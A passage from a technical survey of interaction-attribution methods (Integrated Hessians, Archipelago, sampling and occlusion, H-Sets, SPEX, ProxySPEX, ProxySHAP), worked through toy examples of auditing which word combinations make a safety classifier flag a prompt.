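A neural network first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers can change gradually, unlike a word's presence in the prompt. The gradient measures how fast the classifier's score changes as each number changes.

The gradient at the prompt itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input caused the whole rise. A guard model that gives a prompt a probability of 0.99 is on a similar plateau. Their method, Integrated Gradients, therefore starts from a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

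IG*i*(*x*) = (*xi* − *x′i*) × ∫ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xi* dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Here *f* is the score, *x* is the prompt and *x′* is the baseline, which for text can be an embedding of all zeros. The attributions add up to the difference between the prompt's score and the baseline's. Calculating them requires between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients gives each term one number, so it cannot show that two terms work as a pair. The two methods can also disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients credits only the first input, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. There are also counterexamples to their proof that Integrated Gradients is the only method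 that satisfies certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides new sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, noticed that the attribution of a word such as "girlfriend" is itself a smooth function of the input. They could therefore apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to measure how much "upset" contributes to the attribution of "girlfriend". For two different inputs *i* and *j*, the result is

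Γ*ij*(*x*) = (*xi* − *x′i*)(*xj* − *x′j*) × ∫∫ αβ × ∂²*f*(*x′* + αβ(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xi*∂*xj* dα dβ, with α and β each running from 0 to 1

The second derivative measures how fast the effect of one input changes as the other changes. It is the continuous version of the earlier sum of four scores. A table of all these second derivatives is called a Hessian, which gives Integrated Hessians its name. For text, the method sums the results over all the numbers in each word's embedding.

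#### What it returns for the toy example

Suppose that each word has a dial that runs from 0 (masked) to 1 (present). The simplest function that matches the conjunctive classifier's four scores is 0.05 + 0.05*g* + 0.10*u* + 0.70*gu*, where *g* is the dial for "girlfriend" and *u* the dial for "upset". Its second derivative in *g* and *u* is 0.70 everywhere, and αβ averages 1/4, so Γ is 0.175 in each direction. The full result is:

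| | "girlfriend" | "upset" |
|---|---|---|
| "girlfriend" | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| "upset" | 0.175 | 0.275 |

Each row adds up to that word's Integrated Gradients value, 0.40 or 0.45, and all four cells add up to 0.85, the total rise in the score. The two cells for the pair add up to only 0.35, half of the 0.70 interaction. The other half is in the diagonal cells, which Janizek and colleagues call main effects. An auditor who took the 0.225 for "girlfriend" as the effect of the word alone would therefore overstate that effect more than fourfold.

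The result also depends on what the network does between the four corners. Adding 3.6*g*(1 − *g*)*u*(1 − *u*) to the function doesn't change any masked version's score, because the added expression is zero whenever *g* or *u* is 0 or 1, but it raises the pair's entries from 0.175 to 0.375. A user can't type half a word, so Integrated Hessians partly measures how the classifier treats inputs it will never receive.

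Computing the derivatives requires access to the model's internals. Operators can do this for their own guard models, and anyone can do it for an open model they download, such as Llama Guard, but a ChatGPT user cannot do it for the system they are using. Networks built from ReLU, a function made of two straight pieces, have second derivatives of zero, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU after training with a smoothed version called SoftPlus. The method also requires a choice of baseline, and they average over several when no single one seems natural.

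#### Film reviews and synthetic tests

The text examples come from DistilBERT, a small language model that Janizek and colleagues trained to rate film reviews. In "painfully funny", the word "painfully" has a negative attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny". In "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT is 98.2% confident that the review is positive, and "not" and "bad" interact positively. A simpler network rates the same sentence negative with 97.6% confidence. Its interactions are mostly negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad", which helps explain the mistake.

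Other interactions are harder to interpret. Adding "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" to "a bad movie" raises DistilBERT's confidence in a negative rating only from 0.9981 to 0.9984. The confidence is already so high that each new adjective can add little, so the adjectives interact positively with one another. A reader could mistake this positive interaction for praise.

Janizek and colleagues trained small networks on five random inputs, using targets whose interactions were known. When the target was a sum of products of pairs, Integrated Hessians ranked the interactions on individual examples almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.991. The exactly computed Shapley interaction index scored 0.992, while the Hessian taken only at the input, without a path, scored 0.008. When the target used the larger or smaller of two inputs, Integrated Hessians fell to 0.313 and the Shapley index to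 0.271. This drop is a concern for anyone looking for conjunctive rules, which require both inputs, because taking the smaller of two inputs is one way for a network to implement such a rule.

Integrated Hessians is faster than the Shapley index on long inputs. For 1,000 examples with 500 features each, even a rough sampled version of the Shapley index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians usually needs fewer than 300 points along the path, though each point requires second derivatives. It measures interactions only between pairs of features.

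### Archipelago

In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) object to using an interaction to measure what a group of words contributes. "Bad" and "awful" interact positively in a film review, but most readers would expect an explanation to mark them as negative. Their method, Archipelago, therefore finds interacting groups in one step and measures their contribution in another. It needs only the classifier's scores.

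The detection step computes each pair's interaction twice, once with all the other terms present and once with all of them masked. It squares both numbers and averages them:

strength(*i*, *j*) = ½ × [(interaction with all other terms present)² + (interaction with all other terms masked)²]

In the three-term birthday example, the interaction of "girlfriend" and "upset" was 0.46 with "birthday" present and 0.70 without it. The pair's strength is ½ × (0.46² + 0.70²), or about 0.35. The strength is about 0.03 when "birthday" is paired with either of the other words. Pairs that share a term then merge into larger groups. If an auditor keeps only the strongest pair, the groups are "girlfriend" with "upset", and "birthday" alone.

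The scoring step restores one group to an otherwise masked prompt:

score of group = *f*(group kept, rest at baseline) − *f*(baseline)

For "girlfriend" and "upset", this is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The score includes what each word adds alone (0.05 and 0.10) as well as their interaction (0.70), so it is not an interaction in the sense used so far. The additive classifier from the earlier table also gives 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, although its words do not interact. Only the detection step therefore provides evidence for a conjunctive rule, and an audit should report the two interactions found there along with the group's score. This is especially important because Tsang and colleagues keep a fixed number of pairs, three for text, which will include weak pairs if there are no strong ones.

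The group scores should add up to the total rise in the score, but they do so only if no interaction crosses from one group to another. In the birthday example, the groups score 0.85 and 0, while the full prompt scores 0.61 above the masked one. The difference of −0.24 is the three-word dividend. Merging all three words into one group gives the correct total of 0.61, but the explanation then no longer separates the pair from the word that lowers its score.

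#### When the rule has alternatives

Merging is a bigger problem when several words can fill the same role. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a prompt contains any relationship word and any negative emotion, and 0 otherwise. In the prompt "My girlfriend is upset and my brother is furious", "girlfriend" and "upset" have an interaction of 1 when everything else is masked, but 0 when the rest of the prompt is present, since "brother" and "furious" are enough to trigger the rule. "Girlfriend" and "brother" have an interaction of 0 in the empty context and −1 in the full one, where the score falls only if both are removed. After squaring and averaging, each of the six pairs has a strength of 0.5. Archipelago therefore merges the four words into one group with a score of 1, and the auditor cannot see that one word of each kind is enough to trigger the rule.

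The unsquared numbers would show the pattern. The detection step has to compute them anyway, so an auditor only needs to keep them.

#### Cost and tests

Detecting interactions in a prompt of *n* terms requires *n*² + *n* + 2 scores: one each for the full prompt, the fully masked prompt, every version that keeps only one or two terms, and every version that removes one or two terms. A prompt of twenty terms needs 422 scores. Tsang and colleagues found that adding more contexts, chosen at random, did not change the top pairs much in a sentiment model or an image model.

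Tsang and colleagues also tested detection on artificial functions of forty inputs, some with rules that required twenty particular values at once. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while the other methods, including sampled versions of the Shapley and Shapley-Taylor indices, did about as well as chance. A pair from such a rule interacts only when the other eighteen values are in place. If each value is kept or masked at random, this happens on average once in 262,144 tries, whereas Archipelago always checks the full context. But the functions were chosen to suit the contexts Archipelago examines, so the result is little evidence of how well it detects rules that apply only when some words are present and others are masked.

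A comparison on film reviews measured how well each method's attributions for phrases correlated with people's ratings of the same phrases, using each method's most extreme scores. Archipelago reached a correlation of 0.836, sampling and occlusion 0.794, Integrated Gradients 0.737, Shapley-Taylor 0.286 and Integrated Hessians 0.128. The test was unfair to the interaction methods because people rate the whole meaning of a phrase such as "bad, awful", including what each word contributes, and interaction methods are designed to exclude much of the individual words' contribution. The test also rewards agreement with readers, a problem that tests on artificial languages avoid because the researcher knows the rule in advance.

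### Sampling and occlusion

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) wanted to score a phrase independently of the words next to it. Scores from ordinary masking depend on those words. For example, masking "interesting" in "not interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so "interesting" looks like a negative word.

To score a phrase, sampling and occlusion replaces its neighbours with words drawn from a language model, then compares the classifier's score with the phrase present and masked. It repeats this with new neighbours and averages the differences:

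score of phrase = average over samples of [*f*(phrase kept, neighbours replaced) − *f*(phrase masked, neighbours replaced)]

For each phrase, Jin and colleagues drew twenty samples to replace ten neighbouring words, which takes forty calls to the classifier. The surplus from joining two phrases is the score of the joined phrase minus the scores of its parts. A clustering procedure uses these scores to join neighbouring words into phrases, and phrases into longer ones, until the sentence forms a tree. A tree over twenty words has 39 phrases, so it needs at least 1,560 calls.

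The phrase scores for a sentiment classifier built on BERT, an early language model, correlated at 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.41 for ordinary masking. Volunteers also ranked the resulting trees above those of two older methods for how much they made them trust the model. A later study of hate speech classifiers used the scores in training.

As a check, they also trained a network to rate full reviews normally but invert its ratings of isolated words. It was as accurate on reviews as the original network. Feeding it phrases without surrounding text gave word scores that had a correlation of −0.38 with the expected ones, while the correlation for sampling and occlusion stayed above 0.60. Archipelago's group scores and the dividends of small sets also come from nearly empty prompts, so they could be misleading for the same reason.

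#### Two words far apart

The birthday prompt contains the phrase "girlfriend is upset". Suppose the conjunctive classifier reacts only to "girlfriend" and "upset", and the replacement words never include another relationship or emotion word. When the method scores "girlfriend", it replaces "upset", so "girlfriend" gets 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. "Upset" gets 0.10 in the same way, and the whole phrase gets 0.85. The phrase's surplus over the sum of the two word scores is 0.70, which equals the interaction.

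In the longer sentence "My girlfriend, who spent all of last Saturday baking a cake for the school fair, is upset," fourteen words separate "girlfriend" and "upset". If the method replaces up to ten words on each side of the word it is scoring, "upset" stays in place when it scores "girlfriend", so "girlfriend" gets 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. "Upset" gets 0.80. Both words look dangerous in themselves, although neither adds more than 0.10 alone.

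The tree does not correct this. No phrase shorter than sixteen words contains both key words. If the last step joins the first part of the sentence to "is upset", the first part gets 0.05, because "upset" is among its replaced neighbours. "Is upset" still gets 0.80, because "girlfriend" is too far away to be replaced. The surplus is 0.85 − 0.05 − 0.80 = 0, so the interaction disappears. Replacing the whole surrounding sentence would restore the surplus of 0.70, but the tree would attach it to the entire sentence instead of to two words.

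Jin and colleagues chose a small window because their results stopped improving as it grew, which fitted their view that distant words usually do not interact. That may hold for film reviews, but in a long message about a relationship, the words for the partner and the emotion could easily be in different sentences.

#### Trees that can join distant words

Other phrase trees also allow only unbroken spans. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), for example, works from the top down, splitting the text where the interaction is weakest. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction. It starts with single words and repeatedly joins the two clusters that interact most strongly, even if they aren't adjacent. In its simplest form, the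 method measures the interaction with the usual four scores, keeps the rest of the prompt in place, and ignores the interaction's sign.

In the sentence about the school fair, this procedure would join "girlfriend" and "upset" first. It also does well on "My girlfriend is upset and my brother is furious". With the full prompt in place, the only interacting pairs are the two relationship words and the two emotion words, each with an interaction of −1, so the procedure joins those pairs first. The two clusters then have an interaction of +1, since masking either cluster stops the rule from firing. If the auditor restores the signs, the tree shows that the rule needs either relationship word together with either emotion word.

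Ju and colleagues tested the trees by masking the words each method ranked highest. This lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 62.8 percentage points for their trees, compared with 54.7 and 47.9 for two earlier tree methods. Their procedure did worse throughout when they restored the adjacency restriction. The test shows that the trees picked out influential words, but not that the words were in the right clusters. The procedure needs roughly *n*² attribution scores, which takes a lot of computation for a long prompt. *PE* (2024) proposes a faster way to build trees that can join distant words.

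### H-Sets and other recent work

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to find groups of interacting pixels in image classifiers, then scores the groups in a separate step, as Archipelago does. It computes the Hessian at the input, links pairs of pixels whose second derivative exceeds a threshold, and grows the links into sets. It then scores each set from gradients along a path. Mehrotra and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with SoftPlus produced noisy interactions, so they used a different smooth version of ReLU.

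To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the pixels each method ranked highest and recorded the loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, H-Sets scored between 0.26 and 0.38 across four networks, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 for Archipelago. It was slower, taking 16 to 46 seconds per image compared with Archipelago's 8 to 14. H-Sets also highlighted a meaningless patch that the researchers had planted as a clue in a digit classifier's training images. This is encouraging for finding spurious rules, although the test used a single patch rather than a conjunction of features.

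H-Sets is less suitable for finding a rule like the one in the running example. A Hessian taken only at the input can miss an interaction where the score is flat. Janizek and colleagues illustrate this with a network that scores high when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its score is flat around every actual input, so the Hessian there is zero even though the inputs interact. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the Hessian only for detection, but the scoring step cannot recover a set that detection missed. The threshold also drops negative interactions, because it keeps only positive second derivatives. The set scores are described as estimates of dividends, but they are not dividends, because the printed formula adds up the values of subsets without the alternating signs that remove single-term effects. Mehrotra and colleagues say that extending the method even to image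 models that use tokens is not straightforward.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives to two other measures of a token's influence in language models that generate text. The second derivatives help find tokens that ordinary gradients miss, but the method is designed to score individual tokens rather than combinations of them.

In the comparison below, *n* is the number of terms in the prompt.

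| Method | Access needed | Model calls | Highest order | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | Model internals | Usually under 300 points, with second derivatives at each | 2 | Depends on inputs that no text produces |
| Archipelago | Scores only | *n*² + *n* + 2 | Any, by merging pairs | Hides how the terms in a group combine |
| Sampling and occlusion | Scores, plus a language model for replacements | About 40 per phrase | Any, within an unbroken phrase | Misses distant pairs |
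| Trees without the adjacency restriction | Scores only, in the simplest form | About *n*² attribution scores | Any, by joining clusters | Ignores signs and tests only the full context |
| H-Sets | Model internals | Second derivatives to find sets, then 50 to 100 gradient steps along a path | Any, up to a chosen size | Misses interactions where the score is flat; built for images |

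## Finding interactions in long prompts

A 300-word prompt contains 44,850 pairs of words and 4,455,100 triples. Archipelago would need 90,302 scores to check the pairs alone, even with only two contexts for each. SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP, three methods from 2025 and 2026, instead score several thousand masked versions of the prompt, each with many words missing, and then work out which combinations could have produced those scores. This works only if a small number of combinations account for most of the variation.

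### The Fourier transform over masks

SPEX and ProxySPEX describe the value function with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. The Fourier coefficient of a set of terms *T* is

*F*(*T*) = (1/2ⁿ) × the sum, over every set *S* of terms left in the prompt, of (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| × *v*(*S*)

Here *S* ∩ *T* means the terms of *T* that are still in the prompt. The formula adds the score of a masked version if it contains an even number of the terms in *T*, subtracts it if the number is odd, and divides the total by the number of versions. The coefficients give back every score exactly:

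*v*(*S*) = the sum, over every set *T*, of (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| × *F*(*T*)

The first toy example had a pair-only classifier, which scored 0.70 with both words present and 0.10 otherwise, and an additive classifier, in which each word added 0.30. Their coefficients are:

| Set | Pair-only classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "girlfriend" | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| "upset" | −0.15 | −0.15 |
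| Both | 0.15 | 0 |

A word that raises the score has a negative coefficient, because the formula subtracts the scores of the versions that contain it. Multiplying a coefficient by −2 once for each term in the set gives the Banzhaf index. Here the index for each word is 0.30 in both classifiers, and the index for the pair is 0.60 in one classifier and 0 in the other.

The pair-only column follows from a little algebra. Let *g* be 1 when "girlfriend" is in the prompt and 0 when it is not, and let *G* be −1 and +1 in the same two cases, so that *g* = (1 − *G*)/2. Define *u* and *U* in the same way for "upset". A conjunction that adds *c* to the score when both words are present is then

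*c* × *g* × *u* = *c*/4 − (*c*/4)*G* − (*c*/4)*U* + (*c*/4)*GU*

The conjunction spreads into four coefficients of size *c*/4. With *c* = 0.60, each is 0.15, and the classifier's base score of 0.10 raises the first to 0.25. Neither word affects the score alone, but each has its own coefficient because a random mask leaves the other word in place half of the time. This makes the search much easier, because a method can detect the two words separately and then check the pair.

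For a conjunction of *k* terms, the same algebra gives 2ᵏ coefficients of size *c*/2ᵏ, since a random mask keeps all *k* terms once in 2ᵏ tries on average. An effect of 0.60 gives coefficients of 0.075 for a rule that depends on three words, about 0.019 for five, and 0.0006 for ten. Of 5,000 random masks, about 156 keep five given words and about five keep ten. These methods therefore work well for a rule like "relationship word plus negative emotion", but poorly for one that depends on a whole sentence staying intact.

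Erratic scores also distort Fourier coefficients less than they distort dividends, because each coefficient averages over all the masked versions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPEX* that an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform failed in practice because it amplified errors in the scores. Simple formulas can convert Fourier coefficients into dividends or any of the four indices.

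### Predicting the scores of new masks

SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP all produce a surrogate, and the usual test is to mask the prompt in new random ways and compare the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's scores:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the scores and their average)

A perfect surrogate scores 1. A surrogate that does no better than always predicting the average gets 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

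An additive surrogate can do fairly well on this measure even when it has missed the rule. LIME's surrogate for the pair-only classifier was wrong by 0.15 on all four versions of the prompt. The squared errors add up to 0.09 and the squared differences from the average to 0.27, so *R*² is 0.67. The improvement over a single-term method is therefore more informative than *R*² by itself. Even a high *R*² does not prove faithfulness, because it is measured mostly on text with half of its words missing.

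### Sparsity, low order and hierarchy

The search relies on up to three properties of the value function. The function is sparse if nearly all of its coefficients are close to zero. It is low-order if the large coefficients belong to small sets. It is hierarchical if, whenever a set has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually have large coefficients too.

#### A proof of sparsity

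Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that interactions are sparse under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than a fixed number of terms.
- On average, the model's output rises as more terms are left in the input.
- The average output does not fall too steeply under masking. With *m*′ terms left instead of *m*, it must be at least (*m*′/*m*)ᵖ times as large, for some constant *p*.

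The number of noticeable interactions of any one order then grows at most roughly as a power of *n*, the number of terms, with an exponent slightly different from *p*. This bound is loose if positive and negative interactions of that order nearly cancel. The proof is for dividends, but it extends to Fourier coefficients at low orders because a dividend of *k* terms affects at most 2ᵏ coefficients.

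Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and *p* was around 0.9 to 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, an average of 29 to 51 were at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. Sentences that broke the second condition averaged more, between 43 and 80, but this is still a small share.

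Newer models give similar results. Lou and colleagues found sparse interactions in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, among others. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports sparse interactions across several models and datasets, using 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5% of interactions were enough to predict a model's output on every masked version of an input with very little error.

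We can learn little about long prompts from these percentages. Three percent of the possible interactions among ten words is about 30, but three percent of those among 300 words is a number with 89 digits. The growth of this count with prompt length matters more, and if the proof's conditions hold, it is a better guide to that growth than the percentages.

A safety classifier could break the second condition. In "how to kill a Python process?", the last two words make the request harmless, so masking them may raise the score. Ren and colleagues also list functions that are not sparse at all, including random noise, rules that depend on whether a count is odd or even, and OR rules with many alternatives. A long message full of emotion words could lead to an OR rule of this kind, unless the auditor masks those words together as one term.

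#### Evidence for hierarchy

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured hierarchy with a "direct subset rate". It lists the sets with the largest coefficients, then removes one term at a time from each set. A set's score is the fraction of the resulting smaller sets that are also on the list, and the rate is the average score. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three sets score 1. The last scores ½ because {1} is on the list and {3} is not, so the average is 7/8.

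SPEX was run on 20 inputs from film reviews and image captions until its surrogate for each reached an *R*² above 0.9. The direct subset rate stayed above 80% however many coefficients were counted. Nearly every large set could also be built up one term at a time, with each intermediate set also among those counted.

The words in an important pair may still have no effect by themselves. The pair-only classifier, for example, is perfectly hierarchical in its Fourier coefficients even though neither word has any effect alone. AND rules produce this hierarchy automatically, which explains some of the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found and helps an auditor looking for such a rule. A classifier that reacts when exactly one of two words is present is not hierarchical. Its pair has a large coefficient but the single words have coefficients of zero, so they don't help an auditor find the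 pair. Safety classifiers seem unlikely to learn many rules of that kind.

### SPEX

SPEX chooses its masks in advance so that it can later separate the coefficients. The technique comes from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message that was partly damaged in transmission.

A small example shows the idea. Suppose the prompt has three terms, "girlfriend", "upset" and "birthday", and the classifier is the pair-only one, which ignores "birthday". SPEX might score these four versions instead of all eight:

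| Terms left in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| "girlfriend", "birthday" | 0.10 |
| "upset", "birthday" | 0.10 |
| "girlfriend", "upset" | 0.70 |

In these versions, "birthday" is present exactly when one of the other two words is present without the other. The Fourier formula therefore gives "birthday" and the pair the same signs, so it can only return the sum of their coefficients, (0.10 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.70)/4 = 0.15. This is called aliasing, and it means the 0.15 could come from "birthday", from the pair, or from both.

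To find out, SPEX repeats the four versions with one word switched, adding it where it was missing and removing it where it was present. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that word and leaves the others unchanged. With "birthday" switched, the four scores are again 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and the sum stays at 0.15. With "girlfriend" switched, the scores are 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.10, and the sum becomes −0.15. Switching "upset" also changes the sum to −0.15. The coefficient therefore belongs to "girlfriend" and "upset" together.

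#### Decoding a long prompt

At full size, SPEX assigns every term a random eight-digit binary code and uses the codes to construct 256 masks. The coefficients of all possible sets then fall into 256 sums. If about 100 coefficients are large, each has a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX does this three times with different codes, so each large coefficient has about a 97% chance of being the only large one in its sum at least once.

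Switching the terms one at a time would take 300 rounds for a 300-word prompt. SPEX instead switches groups of terms, chosen using a standard error-correcting code called a BCH code, and needs only 45 rounds besides the original one. Each round shows whether the sign of a sum has changed, and the decoder looks for a small set of terms that would produce the observed pattern of changes. Small coefficients in the same sum may reverse some of the signs. Kang and colleagues set the code to correct five errors, and each term in the set counts as one error, as does each wrong sign. The basic decoder is therefore sure to identify a pair of terms when up to three signs are wrong, but a set of five only when every sign is right. A refined version also uses how clear each sign is and can correct more errors.

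After identifying a set, SPEX estimates the set's coefficient and subtracts that coefficient from every sum it contributed to. Some of those sums may now contain only one large coefficient, which SPEX can then decode. SPEX repeats this process, known as message passing, until it finds no more sets.

#### Results on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a small DistilBERT model that rated film reviews and a three-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions from two datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic based on a passage, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles. The table gives the average *R*² over 10,000 new masks per input. It uses the pairwise form of Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that weights every masked version equally.

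| Task | Length | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | too slow to run |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | too slow to run |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow to run |

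On short inputs, SPEX has little or no advantage over a plain regression on pairs. On long inputs, it predicts better than LIME, much better for reviews and slightly better for DROP. SHAP does far worse, with an *R*² of −6.77 on reviews of 256 to 511 words, because its values are meant to add up to the full prompt's score, not to predict the scores of masked versions.

For reviews of that length, SPEX found about 100 coefficients. This supports sparsity on long inputs, although the coefficients leave about a quarter of the variation unexplained. That quarter may come from many small interactions, or from larger sets that SPEX could not decode.

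The trolley problem is a better model for an audit. Kang and colleagues changed it so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. The researchers used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as the score, which is similar to the difference between a guard model's two logits. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction that also included "pulling" and "lever".

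Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) then checked this by rewording the prompt. They report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to almost zero. This is stronger evidence than *R*² because the reworded prompts are ordinary text, but it doesn't show that all four words are necessary, since they report no test in which only "pulling" and "lever" changed.

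### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX replaces the coded masks with random ones and the decoder with boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method. It has four steps:

1. Mask the prompt at random, leaving each term in with a probability of one half, and record the classifier's scores.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the score from the list of terms left in.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 were enough.
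4. If it improves the predictions, fit those coefficients again to the recorded scores.

A decision tree predicts a score from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. For the pair-only classifier, one tree would be enough. It first checks for "girlfriend" and predicts 0.10 if the word is absent. If the word is present, the tree checks for "upset" and predicts 0.70 if that word is also present and 0.10 if it isn't. Boosting adds many such trees, each trained on the errors left by the ones before it.

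Decision trees are built greedily, one split at a time, so a split on "girlfriend" has to improve the fit before the tree splits on the other word in the pair. The single-word coefficients make this possible. In the pair-only classifier, masks that keep "girlfriend" score 0.40 on average, and the others score 0.10.

The third step works up from the bottom of each tree. At each question about a word, half the sum of the two branches gives the coefficients for sets without that word, and half their difference gives the coefficients for sets with it. In the example, the question about "upset" separates 0.10 from 0.70, which gives 0.40 for the empty set and −0.30 for "upset". At the question about "girlfriend", combining these with the 0.10 from the other branch gives 0.25, −0.15, −0.15 and 0.15, the same values as before. This step needs no further calls to the classifier.

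#### Accuracy and cost

Butler and colleagues ran ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. Their main baseline was the LASSO, a weighted sum of single terms that sets most weights to zero. On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX's *R*² was about 15 to 25% higher than the LASSO's. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks after the LASSO had stopped, as one would expect if interactions explained the difference. On the reviews and captions, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls and took a fifth to a third of the time.

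The approach depends on hierarchy, meaning that interactions among many terms come with interactions among smaller subsets of those terms. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random sets of five terms, with no coefficients for any smaller sets, and boosted trees did badly on it. If the trees predict poorly, the interactions in them may have little to do with the classifier, so an auditor should check the trees' *R*² before reading the list of interactions.

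Searching for interactions sometimes isn't worth the extra computation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads, small components of the model, that one Llama model needs for arithmetic. A method that ignored interactions found a comparable set of heads with 300 evaluations, while ProxySPEX used 500 and searched fewer than a tenth of the heads. The comparison put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, because its developers had used 5,000 evaluations in similar experiments.

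A similar shortcut could work for a blocked prompt. Under random masking, both words of a conjunction show up as important single terms. An auditor could therefore fit single-term weights, pick the ten words with the largest weights, then score all 1,024 combinations of them with the rest of the prompt in place. This would give the exact interactions among those words in that context, but it would miss any rule involving a word outside the shortlist.

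### ProxySHAP

ProxySHAP, Thies and colleagues' estimator, also trains boosted trees on masked scores. It then calculates the chosen interaction index directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients. Each leaf (end point) of a tree applies when certain terms are present and certain others are missing, and a formula gives its contribution to any interaction. In the tree for the pair-only classifier, the leaf for "girlfriend" without "upset" contributes −0.10 to the pair's interaction and the leaf for both words contributes 0.70, for a total of 0.60. The leaf for no "girlfriend" contributes nothing because reaching it doesn't depend on whether "upset" is present.

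This route is faster for deep trees. A tree of depth *d* can have up to about 4ᵈ Fourier coefficients, so ProxySPEX has to discard the smaller ones. In most tests by Thies and colleagues, this route extracted interactions from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than going through Fourier coefficients.

#### The residual correction

The index measures interactions in the trees, which never match the classifier perfectly. ProxySHAP can correct for this by subtracting the trees' predictions from the classifier's scores, estimating the interactions in what remains, and adding those estimates to the index values. If the sample included every possible mask, the corrected values would be exact.

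With a realistic sample, the correction can make the estimates less accurate. It uses each mask to estimate every interaction and gives more weight to masks that the sampling rarely produces. In a 300-word prompt, a mask that leaves only the two words of interest would get a weight of about 45,000, so a few unusual masks can dominate the estimate. For interactions of order *k* ≥ 2, the variance can grow in proportion to *n*^(*k* − 1) divided by the number of masks, where *n* is the number of words. With 5,000 masks and 300 words, that ratio is 0.06 for pairs and 18 for triples.

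Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 terms. For larger inputs, the number of masks should be far greater than *n*^(*k* − 1), and in their medium-sized tests the correction helped only above 10,000 masks. On an image-and-text model with 60 to 72 terms, it made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the explanations. An auditor with a 300-word prompt should probably omit the correction.

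#### Accuracy against known interactions

The tests covered 54 datasets and often compared the estimates with true interaction values, which is a stricter check than predicting new scores. ProxySHAP usually had a smaller error than ProxySPEX and the other estimators, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. True values are hard to obtain for large inputs. For tabular data with more than 25 columns, the model under study was itself a set of boosted trees, which may favour a method based on trees. But ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of models, including language models that rated film reviews.

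The number and depth of trees also matter. For inputs with many terms, 2,000 shallow trees did better than the default 100 deeper ones when few masks were available. Neither these experiments nor those on SPEX and ProxySPEX used a safety classifier.

### Calls and running time

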